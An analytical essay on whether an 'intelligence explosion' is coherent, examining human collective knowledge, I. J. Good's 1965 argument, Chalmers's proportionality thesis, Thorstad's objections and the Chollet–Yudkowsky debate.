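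Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives a real example of gradual growth, borrowed from the writer Ramez Naam. Engineers at the chip maker Intel use computers to design faster chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. Growth has continued this way without an abrupt explosion. But people did part of the work in every round, so the case is weak evidence of how fast things would go without them. The spread of human techne is a reason to expect machines to overtake people at different times in different tasks, but only a weak reason to expect them to do so slowly.

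### When brains did change

Hominin brains roughly tripled in volume over about three million years. Antikythera's *Other Minds*, a chapter of a 2025 book by Agüera y Arcas, explains this growth as an arms race. Those who were better at predicting what others would do had more descendants, who were in turn harder to predict. He calls the resulting rapid increase in brain volume a social intelligence explosion. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 paper he co-wrote, which says no earlier explosion was an upgrade to individual "cognitive hardware". If larger brains were part of the first explosion, it included such an upgrade.

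The role of group size is also in dispute. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that monkeys and apes that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. But in *Reading wild minds*, researchers had seven primate species play simple competitive games against humans, and inferred from the animals' choices how well they anticipated the other player. Brain volume predicted the differences between species, but group size did not. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. *The lemur baseline* lists general learning ability, finding food and social life as possible reasons for large brains, and notes that more than one could be true. So Evans and colleagues are too confident about why brains grew, although the growth itself is well established.

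The most recent event that may reflect a change in the brain is the "creative explosion" of about 50,000 years ago, when art and more varied tools became common in Europe. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* attributes it to a specialisation of the brain, such as for language. Krakauer attributes the cognitive explosion of the last 50,000 years to the accumulation of tools, including symbols and institutions. Older finds count against a sudden change of either kind. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving ochre and making shell beads more than 70,000 years ago.

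The ability to learn to read is presumably much older than writing, which appeared only about 5,000 years ago. The ancestors of Aboriginal Australians reached Australia some 50,000 years ago or more, yet Aboriginal Australians learn to read as readily as anyone else when they have the same schooling.

### What toddlers do better than apes

If a forager's brain was already capable of reading, what had evolved in it? *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tests whether humans simply have more general intelligence than other apes or have a special talent for learning from each other.

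*Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes a study in which researchers gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool. The children and the chimpanzees each solved roughly two-thirds of these. The social tasks included following someone's gaze and learning a solution by watching it. In one, an experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. Children copied the method, while apes bit the tube or tried to break it. Overall, the children solved about three-quarters of the social tasks and the apes about a third.

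If the children simply had greater general intelligence, they should have done better on both kinds of task. They didn't, so Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the human difference lies mainly in skills for taking part in a culture. If so, the difference begins as an individual capability, but its main use is to give a child access to collective knowledge.

There are several reasons for caution. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons got largely the same results as the apes, although monkeys' brains are much smaller. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. Tasks that barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee may also be too coarse to detect a difference in physical reasoning between a chimpanzee and a child. The children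 were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and the experimenters in the social tasks were human, like the children.

The experiment also doesn't show that the social advantage is innate. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that human babies may learn from people out of a habit they form while they are helpless. A young chimpanzee can explore, but a human baby has to stay put for months and watches its caregivers. On this account, the children in the experiment, who were two and a half, had been practising learning from people for most of their lives.

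### How a population can lose a skill

If people depend on learning from each other, the skills of a group might depend on how many people there are to learn from. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) put this into a model. In each generation, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better. The average skill then changes by

*−α + β (0.577 + ln N)*

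per generation. N is the number of learners and ln the natural logarithm. The most common result of copying falls short of the expert by α, so α is large for skills that are difficult to learn, and β measures how widely the results vary. The logarithm comes from the expert's lead. The best of many people is usually further above the average than the best of a few, so a larger population copies from a better model.

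For a difficult skill with α = 9 and β = 1, the average skill level rises by about 0.8 per generation among 10,000 people but falls by about 0.1 among 4,000. An easier skill with α = 7 improves in both populations. Everyone in the model learns equally well, so a group can lose its hardest skills even though no member is less capable than their ancestors.

Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. The island had perhaps 4,000 inhabitants. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than Aboriginal people on the mainland. They had no bone tools, fishing nets or boomerangs, and they did not eat scaled fish. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish bones in older layers, so people there had once made bone tools and eaten fish.

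In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both the model and its application. Children in foraging societies learn mainly from parents and other relatives, and if learners don't seek out the most skilled person in the whole population, its size matters much less. Comparisons of foraging peoples had also linked complex toolkits more to risky environments than to population size. The lack of boomerangs in Tasmania is a loss only if earlier Tasmanians had them, and giving up fish may have been sensible where other food was plentiful. Henrich and other modellers defended their approach in a reply the same year.

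Evidence from other islands favours Henrich. Kline and Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Pacific societies and found more in larger populations. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. But ten societies is a small sample, and they differed in more than population.

Experiments can vary group size while holding other conditions fixed. Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. The larger groups lost less of what they started with and improved it more often. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) passed an image-editing task along ten "generations" of students. Performance improved over the generations when students could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one.

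Fay and colleagues (2019) found the opposite with paper planes. Flight distances improved over generations when each person saw one predecessor's plane, but not when they saw two or four. The larger sets contained better planes, but people may have had trouble keeping track of the planes and picking out the best.

Having more people to learn from therefore helps only if learners can recognise a good example and copy it. Population size is thus an unreliable predictor, and the Tasmanian case remains uncertain. If the Tasmanians lost skills, their collective knowledge shrank, but neither side of the dispute suggests that they had become less intelligent as individuals.

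### Do groups have a general intelligence?

A library contains more knowledge than any of its readers, but few people would call it intelligent. To be intelligent in the way a person is, a group would need something closer to the general ability psychologists infer from IQ tests. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for such an ability in groups by testing them the way Spearman had studied individuals.

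In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. The second study used 152 groups of two to five people, bringing the total to 699 participants. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the first study and 44 percent in the second. This is comparable to the 40 to 60 percent that Krakauer gives for individuals.

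The groups in the first study then played checkers against a computer. Their *c* scores correlated with the results at 0.52, while their members' average intelligence correlated at only 0.18. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the brightest member's (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26), and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41). Groups with more women also did better, largely because women scored higher on the eyes test.

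Evans and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that intelligence has always involved the interaction of different perspectives, but later researchers have questioned nearly every part of the result. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from six samples and concluded that the support for a general factor was weak. They pointed out that correlations between task scores can arise simply because some groups make little effort on any task. Barlow and Dennis (2016) found no single factor in groups that worked together online. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three new studies with 312 people and did find a group factor, but the members' IQs accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect.

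Woolley and collaborators answered with a meta-analysis, led by Riedl (2021), of 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The meta-analysis used far more data than the critics had, though much of it came from the researchers who had proposed the factor. Some groups are probably better than others across a range of tasks, but it is much less certain how much of that is due to anything beyond the members' own ability.

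Even a well-established *c* would show only that some groups do better than others. Like *g*, it describes differences among test-takers who do the same tests, so it can't show whether groups are more intelligent than individuals, or whether groups today are more intelligent than groups in Sumer. Whether groups outperform individuals depends on the task. Laughlin and colleagues (2006) found that groups of three to five solved a code-breaking problem better than the best of the same number of people working alone. But people who brainstorm separately and pool their lists usually produce more ideas than people who brainstorm together.

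Whether a group can be intelligent in the same sense as its members depends on the definition. A group can meet Legg and Hutter's definition if it has goals and pursues them successfully in varied surroundings, as some firms do. It can also meet Woodrow's definition, the capacity to acquire capacity, if it becomes better at training its recruits. It cannot meet the definition of individual capability, because a group without its helpers is no longer a group.

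### Which explosions survive

The line between a mind and its culture isn't perfectly sharp, because people can carry some cultural tools in their heads. The Pirahã of the Amazon have no words for exact numbers. Frank and colleagues (2008) found that Pirahã speakers could match the number of objects in front of them, but made mistakes when they had to remember the number. A person who has learned to count can remember it without help or equipment. So language raised what individuals could do, even apart from any change it required in the brain, and schooling in reading and arithmetic did the same on a smaller scale.

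| Change | Individual capability | Collective knowledge | Problem-solving power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger hominin brains | Large rise | Slow rise | Rise |
| Language | Rise | Large rise | Large rise |
| Farming | No known rise | Rise | More people fed from the same land |
| Writing and institutions | Some rise among the educated | Large rise | Large rise |
| Industry | Some rise, as on IQ tests | Very large rise | Very large rise |

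If intelligence means individual capability, the growth of the brain and the arrival of language count as large increases. They are hard to call explosions, since brain growth took millions of years and nobody knows how long language took to develop. Farming, writing and industry count as explosions only if intelligence means collective knowledge or problem-solving power.

Industrialization has the best claim to count as growth in intelligence. Output per person grew very slowly for thousands of years, but by the usual estimates it has risen more than tenfold worldwide since 1820. Better machines and methods also helped people make still better ones. Someone born in 1820 could have seen railways, the telegraph and electric light arrive, though her aptitude for learning was presumably much the same as a Sumerian scribe's.

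## I. J. Good's argument of 1965: does "intelligence" keep one meaning throughout?

In all of these earlier cases, people did part of the work in every round of improvement. The British statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase "intelligence explosion" to describe what might happen once machines could do all of it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought that somebody would probably build one before the end of the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

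The argument takes up only two sentences of his paper. In steps, including one (step 4) that he left unstated, it goes like this:

1. There will be an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine will be better at designing machines than any person.
4. People will have designed the ultraintelligent machine.
5. So it will be able to design a better machine than they could, and therefore a better machine than itself.
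6. The same will be true of that machine and of each of its successors.
7. So there will be an intelligence explosion, which will leave human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 is about any one person, but step 5 is about the people who designed the machine, probably a large organisation with computers and laboratories. A machine can surpass each of them without surpassing all of them together. Suppose a thousand engineers took two years to design the machine, and it does as much design work as ten of them. It is far better than any one person, but working alone it would need two hundred years to design a successor that took the same amount of work. *Why AI may not foom* makes the same point about a much more capable machine. An AI that matched all the world's AI researchers combined would make progress at their rate, so it might take decades to double its own intelligence.

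### The argument under each reading

The gap is easy to miss because "surpass" doesn't specify what help either side may use.

Under *individual capability*, step 1 means that a machine working unaided will far outdo any unaided person at every intellectual task. Step 3 follows from this, but step 5 does not, because nobody designs a modern computer unaided. Good's own machine doesn't fit this reading either. He proposed giving it a large ordinary computer and a multimillion-dollar information-retrieval system, since these would add little to the total cost. His definition leaves open whether the person it is compared with has similar aids.

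If intelligence means *collective knowledge*, the machine must hold more than any person can learn. Good estimated that a person can learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and said that a machine could already store that many. Step 1 was therefore nearly true in this sense in 1965, and no explosion followed. Step 5 requires the machine to add to the whole community's knowledge of machine design faster than the community does. That could happen, but people could read what it added, so it is less clear that they would be left behind.

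If intelligence means *problem-solving power*, an ultraintelligent machine is one that outdoes people when each side uses everything available to it. Step 5 then follows, as long as "people" means the whole organisation. But step 1 becomes a much stronger claim, and a machine could beat every individual expert without establishing it. Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in close partnership until someone built an ultraintelligent machine, so the machine would have to beat those partnerships.

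### Replacing the designers

Good's machine surpasses people at *every* intellectual activity, including managing engineers and checking their work, so it can replace any member of the organisation. To replace a thousand of them, it has to work very fast, run in many copies, or find a way of designing machines that takes less work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three corresponding forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises.

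A *speed* superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. If the machine is only as good as each of the thousand engineers, it has to work a thousand times as fast as a person to finish its successor in two years. The weakness of this reply is that the outside world doesn't speed up with the machine. If a test chip takes a month to make, the machine still has to wait a month.

A *collective* superintelligence, such as a thousand copies of the machine, consists of many smaller intellects and improves as they become more numerous or better organised. Good could hardly have relied on making copies, since he reckoned that simulating one brain might cost a hundred billion dollars. Copying software costs almost nothing, although every copy needs hardware to run on. This form is best at work that divides into parts, as much of engineering does. But unlike a thousand different people, copies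 of one machine may all have the same blind spots.

A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. One such machine might beat an organisation at a problem where adding people doesn't help much. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Adding people helps more in designing a computer, because that includes a lot of fairly ordinary work.

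For software, copying is the most convincing of these replies. It makes the argument work, but it counts a thousand machines as a single intelligent thing, so the thousand engineers must be counted the same way. The explosion then starts with the first group of machines that outdoes the designers and all their tools, rather than with the first machine that outdoes any person. This may happen later than Good's argument suggests, or it may happen sooner, because the machines only need to be good at design, whereas Good's definition requires them to surpass people at every intellectual activity.

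### How the gains add up

Even if the first machines outdo their designers, step 6 needs a further assumption, which Chalmers made explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human, from AI+, which surpasses the most intelligent human, and AI++, which is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. He assumes that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. All three premises hold only "absent defeaters", such as disasters, a lack of interest in building better machines, or active prevention.

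The last premise depends on what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose the designers have a capacity of 100 and the best machine they can build has a capacity of 110. That machine is 10 percent more capable than they are, so by the thesis it can build a machine at least 10 percent more capable than the best they could build, which gives 121. The next machine reaches 133, and so on. The middle column of this table shows the least that the thesis requires, and the columns beside it show what happens if the gains shrink or grow instead.

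| Generation | Gain halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | Gain stays at 10% | Gain rises by two points each time (10%, 12%, 14%...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 116 | 121 | 123 |
| 3 | 118 | 133 | 140 |
| 5 | 121 | 161 | 192 |
| 10 | 121 | 259 | 563 |
| 20 | 121 | 673 | about 15,000 |

All three series start with the same machine. In the first, capacity never reaches 122. A hundredfold increase takes 49 generations in the second series and 19 in the third.

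If every generation needs a year, the second series takes half a century, so Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, in which each generation of machines also works faster. If the first generation takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into four years. Physics rules out an infinite number of generations, but Chalmers sees little reason to think that human thought is near the physical limits.

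The table assumes that the 100 is the capacity of whoever designed the first machine. Chalmers assumes this without argument when he defines AI+ as surpassing the most intelligent *human* but then treats the first AI+ as more intelligent than its *creator*. If the creator is an organisation with a capacity of 5,000 and its best engineer has a capacity of 100, a machine at 110 qualifies as AI+ but cannot start the series by itself. So this reconstruction has the same gap as Good's original.

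The table also assumes a ratio scale, since "10 percent more" means nothing on an ordinal or interval scale. Chalmers grants that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic scale, the middle column rises in equal steps, so each step is a smaller percentage than the one before. He replies that only measures that agree with our intuitions about intelligence are of interest. But we can hardly judge by intuition whether one engineer is 10 percent or 20 percent more intelligent than another.

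### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires a capacity G that is *self-amplifying*, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with G. People must be able to create systems with more G than they have. Large enough increases in G must also always raise some other capacity H that people care about. Then, unless something prevents it, both G and H will explode. G might be programming ability, for example, and H some kind of reasoning.

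If this works, the argument no longer depends on whether general intelligence exists. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) calls that debate a red herring for this reason. Even if Brock is right that intelligence is not a quantity, programming ability might still explode. The gap between one person and an organisation also disappears if "people" means all the designers together with their tools. The problem of scale remains, because the argument still compares ratios of G, but G can now be something countable, such as the number of months of a human team's work that a system can do in one month.

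But H then needs its own argument, because a system might become better and better at writing its successor's code without becoming better at medicine. Chalmers calls it an open question how far such capacities go together, and he warns that correlations found in humans may not hold in machines. His example of a doubtful H is happiness. Better designers need not be happier, although they might be better at creating happy systems if they chose to. He suspects that enough capacities will go together to make any explosion interesting, but he gives little evidence for this.

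### Counting the resources

Some researchers prefer to keep the word and define it more narrowly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe an intelligence explosion as human-level AI leading fairly rapidly to systems that far surpass "biological humanity as a whole", a much higher bar than Good's "any man". They credit their definition of intelligence to Yudkowsky. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* explains that definition by starting with *optimisation power*, an agent's power to shape the world according to its preferences, which is how Legg and Hutter define intelligence. In MIRI's definition, intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used. This is the same kind of efficiency measure by which Gates's ten billion dollars made no one more intelligent.

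MIRI's definition, which measures intelligence by how much a machine gets done per unit of resources, excludes much of what rescued Good's argument. If a thousand copies of a machine do a thousand times the work on a thousand times the hardware, they are as intelligent as one copy. Good had suggested that a machine that refused to design a successor might still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. The equipment would make it more powerful, but not more intelligent unless it also got more done per unit of resources. Conversely, a programmer who halves the computation a machine needs doubles its intelligence, even if the machine achieves nothing new.

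An explosion in this sense therefore has to be an explosion of efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes roughly that, arguing that once AI systems can do all AI research, progress in software alone could plausibly keep accelerating even if the hardware stayed the same. Holding the hardware fixed is useful because it separates the effect of better design from that of more spending.

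The definition doesn't specify which resources to count, though. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that did the work of a hundred engineers on 20 megawatts would use as much power as a million brains. Per watt, it would be ten thousand times less intelligent than an engineer, but per dollar it might be more intelligent, since a hundred engineers are expensive. MIRI admits that the definition is imprecise, and replies that engineers made progress on self-driving cars for decades without agreeing on what counted as one. That is a good reason to proceed with the research, but an argument about proportionate gains still has to specify what the gains are proportionate to.

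### From thinking to getting things done

In *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"*, Vinding complains more broadly that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts in arguments of this kind, from cognitive ability to the ability to achieve goals. He was responding to the claim that intelligence is the only advantage people have over lions. He points out that a clever head without arms or legs could not escape from a lion. People dominate lions because they also have hands, vocal cords and a brain that can absorb culture, and because these let them build up tools over many generations.

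This complaint applies less to Good's argument than to most. His argument only needs the machines to achieve one goal, designing better machines, and much of that work is cognitive. But someone still has to make the chips and run the experiments, so better thinking alone may not get a better machine built. People also usually care about step 7 because they expect the machines to be able to do whatever they want. That takes what Jebari and Lundborg call techne as well as intelligence, and Good gave no argument that the machines would have this ability.

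Vinding goes further and doubts that there is any "special intelligence thing" to explode. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things, and asks why nobody fears that GDP will suddenly explode when it reaches a certain level. The comparison supports him less than he thinks, because such a number can start growing much faster, as world output per person did in the industrial age. But that rise took two centuries and a huge number of separate inventions, which is closer to the gradual progress Vinding expects than to Good's explosion.

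### Do the gains keep up?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes step 6 rather than the meaning of "intelligence". He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he doubts that their intelligence will then grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires.

Thorstad argues that such extraordinary growth requires extraordinary evidence. In Bostrom's model, for example, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen, and then approaches infinity. Fast growth often levels off. World population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that, in a famous model from 1960, it became infinite by 2026. Thorstad's objection is strong against Bostrom's model but weaker against Chalmers's argument, which only requires AI+ to become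 AI++ within decades. Thorstad himself calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty.

His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers doubled chip capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold over that time, so they had to pay for far more research.

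Whether this prevents an explosion depends on how fast the ideas get harder. Suppose that the machines' design capacity first doubles in a year, and that with each doubling they do twice as much research per month. Growth then speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the one before, and slows down if it needs more. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. In Thorstad's own example, productivity fell eighteen-fold over some 21 doublings of chip capacity, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more research than the last. That is well short of the difficulty that would stop an explosion, provided that chips with twice the capacity made their designers twice as productive.

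They almost certainly did not. Another of his objections is that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance at chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding has grown only linearly. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Whether growth is linear, however, again depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither the rating nor the odds measure the ability to design AI. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. For example, a slightly better chess player wins only slightly more games but will win most long matches.

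Thorstad also warns of bottlenecks. If a design cycle takes nine weeks of thinking and one week of experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only shorten it to one week. This limits the speed reply in particular, but it does not rule out rapid progress, since a tenfold speed-up would be enormous and better designers may find ways to shorten the experiments. His remaining objection is that physical resources and laws will eventually slow any growth. This implies that an explosion must end, but not that it will end near the human level.

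Thorstad is most convincing about the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by observing that a relatively small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also confuses intelligence with design capacity, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. One could add that the early machines took teams of engineers to build. So the thesis has very little evidence behind it, although nobody has refuted it. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also attributes the experts' disagreement mainly to a lack of strong evidence.

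### Is a loose concept enough?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that critics demand too much precision. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), an essay in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, he argues that concepts are bundles of useful correlations. Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling and a grip test. "Strength" is a meaningful word even if it may be impossible to say whether Tyson or Arnold Schwarzenegger is stronger. Alexander thinks the abilities that make up intelligence are about as closely correlated as those that make up strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands at 0.76.

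He then imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. This "strength explosion" doesn't require a precise theory of strength, so an intelligence explosion doesn't require a precise theory of intelligence.

This is a good answer to the claim that an intelligence explosion is meaningless, and Alexander says he means only to show that the idea is coherent. But a loose concept works best for comparisons as lopsided as Tyson and the grandmother. A machine and the organisation that built it are more like Tyson and Schwarzenegger, because each may be better at some things. His correlations also come mostly from individual people and animals, and may not hold for machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is better at arithmetic than anyone but cannot read. And one box of steroids makes a person stronger only once. An explosion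 would need a long row of boxes, each making the person strong enough to open the next, which is the proportionality thesis again.

Alexander also shifts between meanings of "intelligence". He counts writing as an earlier intelligence explosion because it made people smarter "in a practical sense", though it mainly increased collective knowledge. He counts iodine supplements as another because they raised IQs by a few points, which is a gain in individual capability.

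### The argument without the word

Good's argument looks different after a substitution test. Without "intelligence", it might go like this:

1. One day AI systems, counting all their copies and hardware, will do more AI design work in a year than the people who built them could do with all their tools.
2. Nobody will stop them, and they will have the chips, electricity and experiments that they need.
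3. Each doubling of the design work they can do in a year will take less than twice as much work as the doubling before it.
4. So their design work will grow faster and faster until they approach some limit.

This version keeps one meaning throughout and avoids the gap, because step 1 compares one whole organisation with another. The objection that general intelligence does not exist no longer applies, but Thorstad's doubts about bottlenecks and ideas becoming harder to find are still reasons to question steps 2 and 3. These doubts now concern measurable amounts, and AI companies began publishing relevant figures in 2026.

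Vinding's objection still applies to the further claim that people will also be left far behind in science, war or politics. Each of these needs a separate argument, because a machine that can design a better machine may be no better at persuading a parliament than the engineers it replaced.

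## Chollet against Yudkowsky: is civilisation already a self-improving intelligence?

Good's argument is weaker if the machine has to outdo a whole organisation rather than one engineer. The AI researcher François Chollet went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence belongs to civilisation, which has improved itself for thousands of years without an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He tried to show only that Chollet's arguments against an explosion fail, not that one will happen.

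### Chollet's argument

In steps, the essay goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence depends on its situation. A brain can solve problems only with a suitable body, upbringing and environment.
2. For people today, the environment sets the limit, not the brain.
3. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, institutions and other people.
4. Civilisation, which consists of all these parts, uses its tools to make better tools. So it already improves itself.
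5. Its progress has been roughly linear, because whenever one part improves, another part holds it back.
6. AI systems will be further parts of civilisation, so progress will continue at much the same pace.

For step 1, Chollet imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus and says it might not survive more than a few days. He also mentions children who grew up without human contact and could no longer learn to speak. For step 2, he points out that people with extraordinary IQs don't take over the world or solve every great problem. In a later interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he says Einstein might have remained a patent clerk if he hadn't come across a big problem at the right time.

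The interview also explains step 5. A device that accelerates in proportion to its own acceleration does not reach infinite speed, because air resistance also grows. Science meets similar resistance, since a physicist who wants to advance quantum mechanics today has to learn far more than its founders did, coordinate with more colleagues and pay for more expensive experiments.

### Is any intelligence general?

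Chollet denies that there is such a thing as general intelligence, and cites the "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that "all possible problems" includes worlds without any regularity, in which a thousand heads in a row tell you nothing about the next flip. In our world the past is a guide to the future, and some methods can use far more of its patterns than others. He compares several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased:

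- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a chance of *(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)* after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50 percent and can learn any bias. After 73 heads in 100 flips, it gives 72.5 percent.
- A person can also notice an order. After HTTHTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule gives heads a 36 percent chance, but a person is almost sure that heads comes next.

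Each of these predictors handles more kinds of sequence than the one before. None is best in every possible world, so the theorem is true, but it doesn't prevent a machine from being more general than a person. I think this answers the objection based on the theorem, though the coin examples only rank the predictors and don't show how much more general one is than another.

Chollet's view is also milder than his slogan. In the interview he says that all intelligent systems have some degree of generality but specialise in one category of problems. Yudkowsky agrees that people are not absolutely general and would be helpless in a universe where scientific induction failed. So on this point they differ mainly over how general an intelligence must be to be called general.

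### Chimpanzees in the same environment

Yudkowsky tests Chollet's arguments mainly by applying them to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee, like a person, depends on its body and surroundings and is a small part of a larger system. Yet humans, on the same planet, became far more capable. If such dependence ruled out machines that far surpass people, it would also have ruled out people who far surpass chimpanzees.

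The comparison is closer when both species have the same upbringing. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Apes who learned signs instead of speech did much better, but none went on to read books or design tools. An environment full of knowledge is of limited use to a brain that can't absorb it, though the isolated children Chollet describes suggest that even a human brain is limited without one.

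So the chimpanzee example shows that the environment doesn't always set the limit, but not that the brain sets it now. The earlier comparison of toddlers with apes suggested that the human advantage lies mainly in learning from others, and Chollet could say that once brains were good enough for that, the limit became what there was to learn. Yudkowsky fairly asks why anyone should think that humans happen to be at the upper bound, but his question isn't evidence of how much there is to gain beyond the human level.

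Yudkowsky is more convincing about geniuses. Chollet infers from their ordinary lives that a superhuman brain would not achieve much more than a clever person. But no genius has had a brain a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster, and none could have been born with a complex new mental ability. If such an ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the combination. People therefore differ very little compared with how much minds could differ, and we can learn little from the most gifted people about what a machine could do.

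### Two boundaries

Chollet claims that no single AI will be able to design a better AI, because no single person can. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries. The program used none of their games, and within three days it played better than any of them. So one system can outdo civilisation at a problem, and Chollet has to explain why designing AI is different.

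A plausible reason is that ideas are easier to test in Go than in AI research. A Go program can play another game inside the computer, and the rules determine who won. Testing an idea for a better AI may require a long and expensive experiment, and it is less obvious what counts as success. This slows the work, but one system could still do it.

The two men also describe the example differently, and both correctly, because they draw the system boundary in different places. Yudkowsky draws it around the finished program. Chollet also includes the engineers, the chip factories and the mathematics behind AlphaGo Zero, so in his description civilisation improved its own ability at Go.

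They also disagree about what counts as self-improvement. Chollet includes robots that build better robots and money that earns more money. Yudkowsky replies that by this standard any process with a positive feedback loop qualifies, including a nuclear explosion, in which neutrons release more neutrons. He prefers to distinguish loops by their speed. He also says it hardly matters whether an intelligent system consists of one agent or a hundred, as long as the whole pursues goals coherently.

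Whether civilisation is already a self-improving intelligence therefore depends mostly on how those words are defined. Civilisation qualifies if intelligence means problem-solving power and any feedback loop counts as self-improvement. The case is much less clear if intelligence requires coherent goals, because civilisation's members spend a good part of their effort working against each other.

### What they still disagree about

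Chollet and Yudkowsky agree on a lot if we set aside the words "intelligence" and "self-improving". Both would say that people rely on tools and shared knowledge, that they use these to make better tools and add to that knowledge, and that no brain achieves much in isolation. They disagree about whether technology would advance much faster if researchers could suddenly think much better or faster while everything around them stayed the same.

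Chollet says that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast in a virtual world, with ordinary computers and no new experiments in physics or biology. He would expect their progress to be perhaps fifty times as fast. If their computers were a thousand times as fast instead, he would expect progress to be at most five times as fast.

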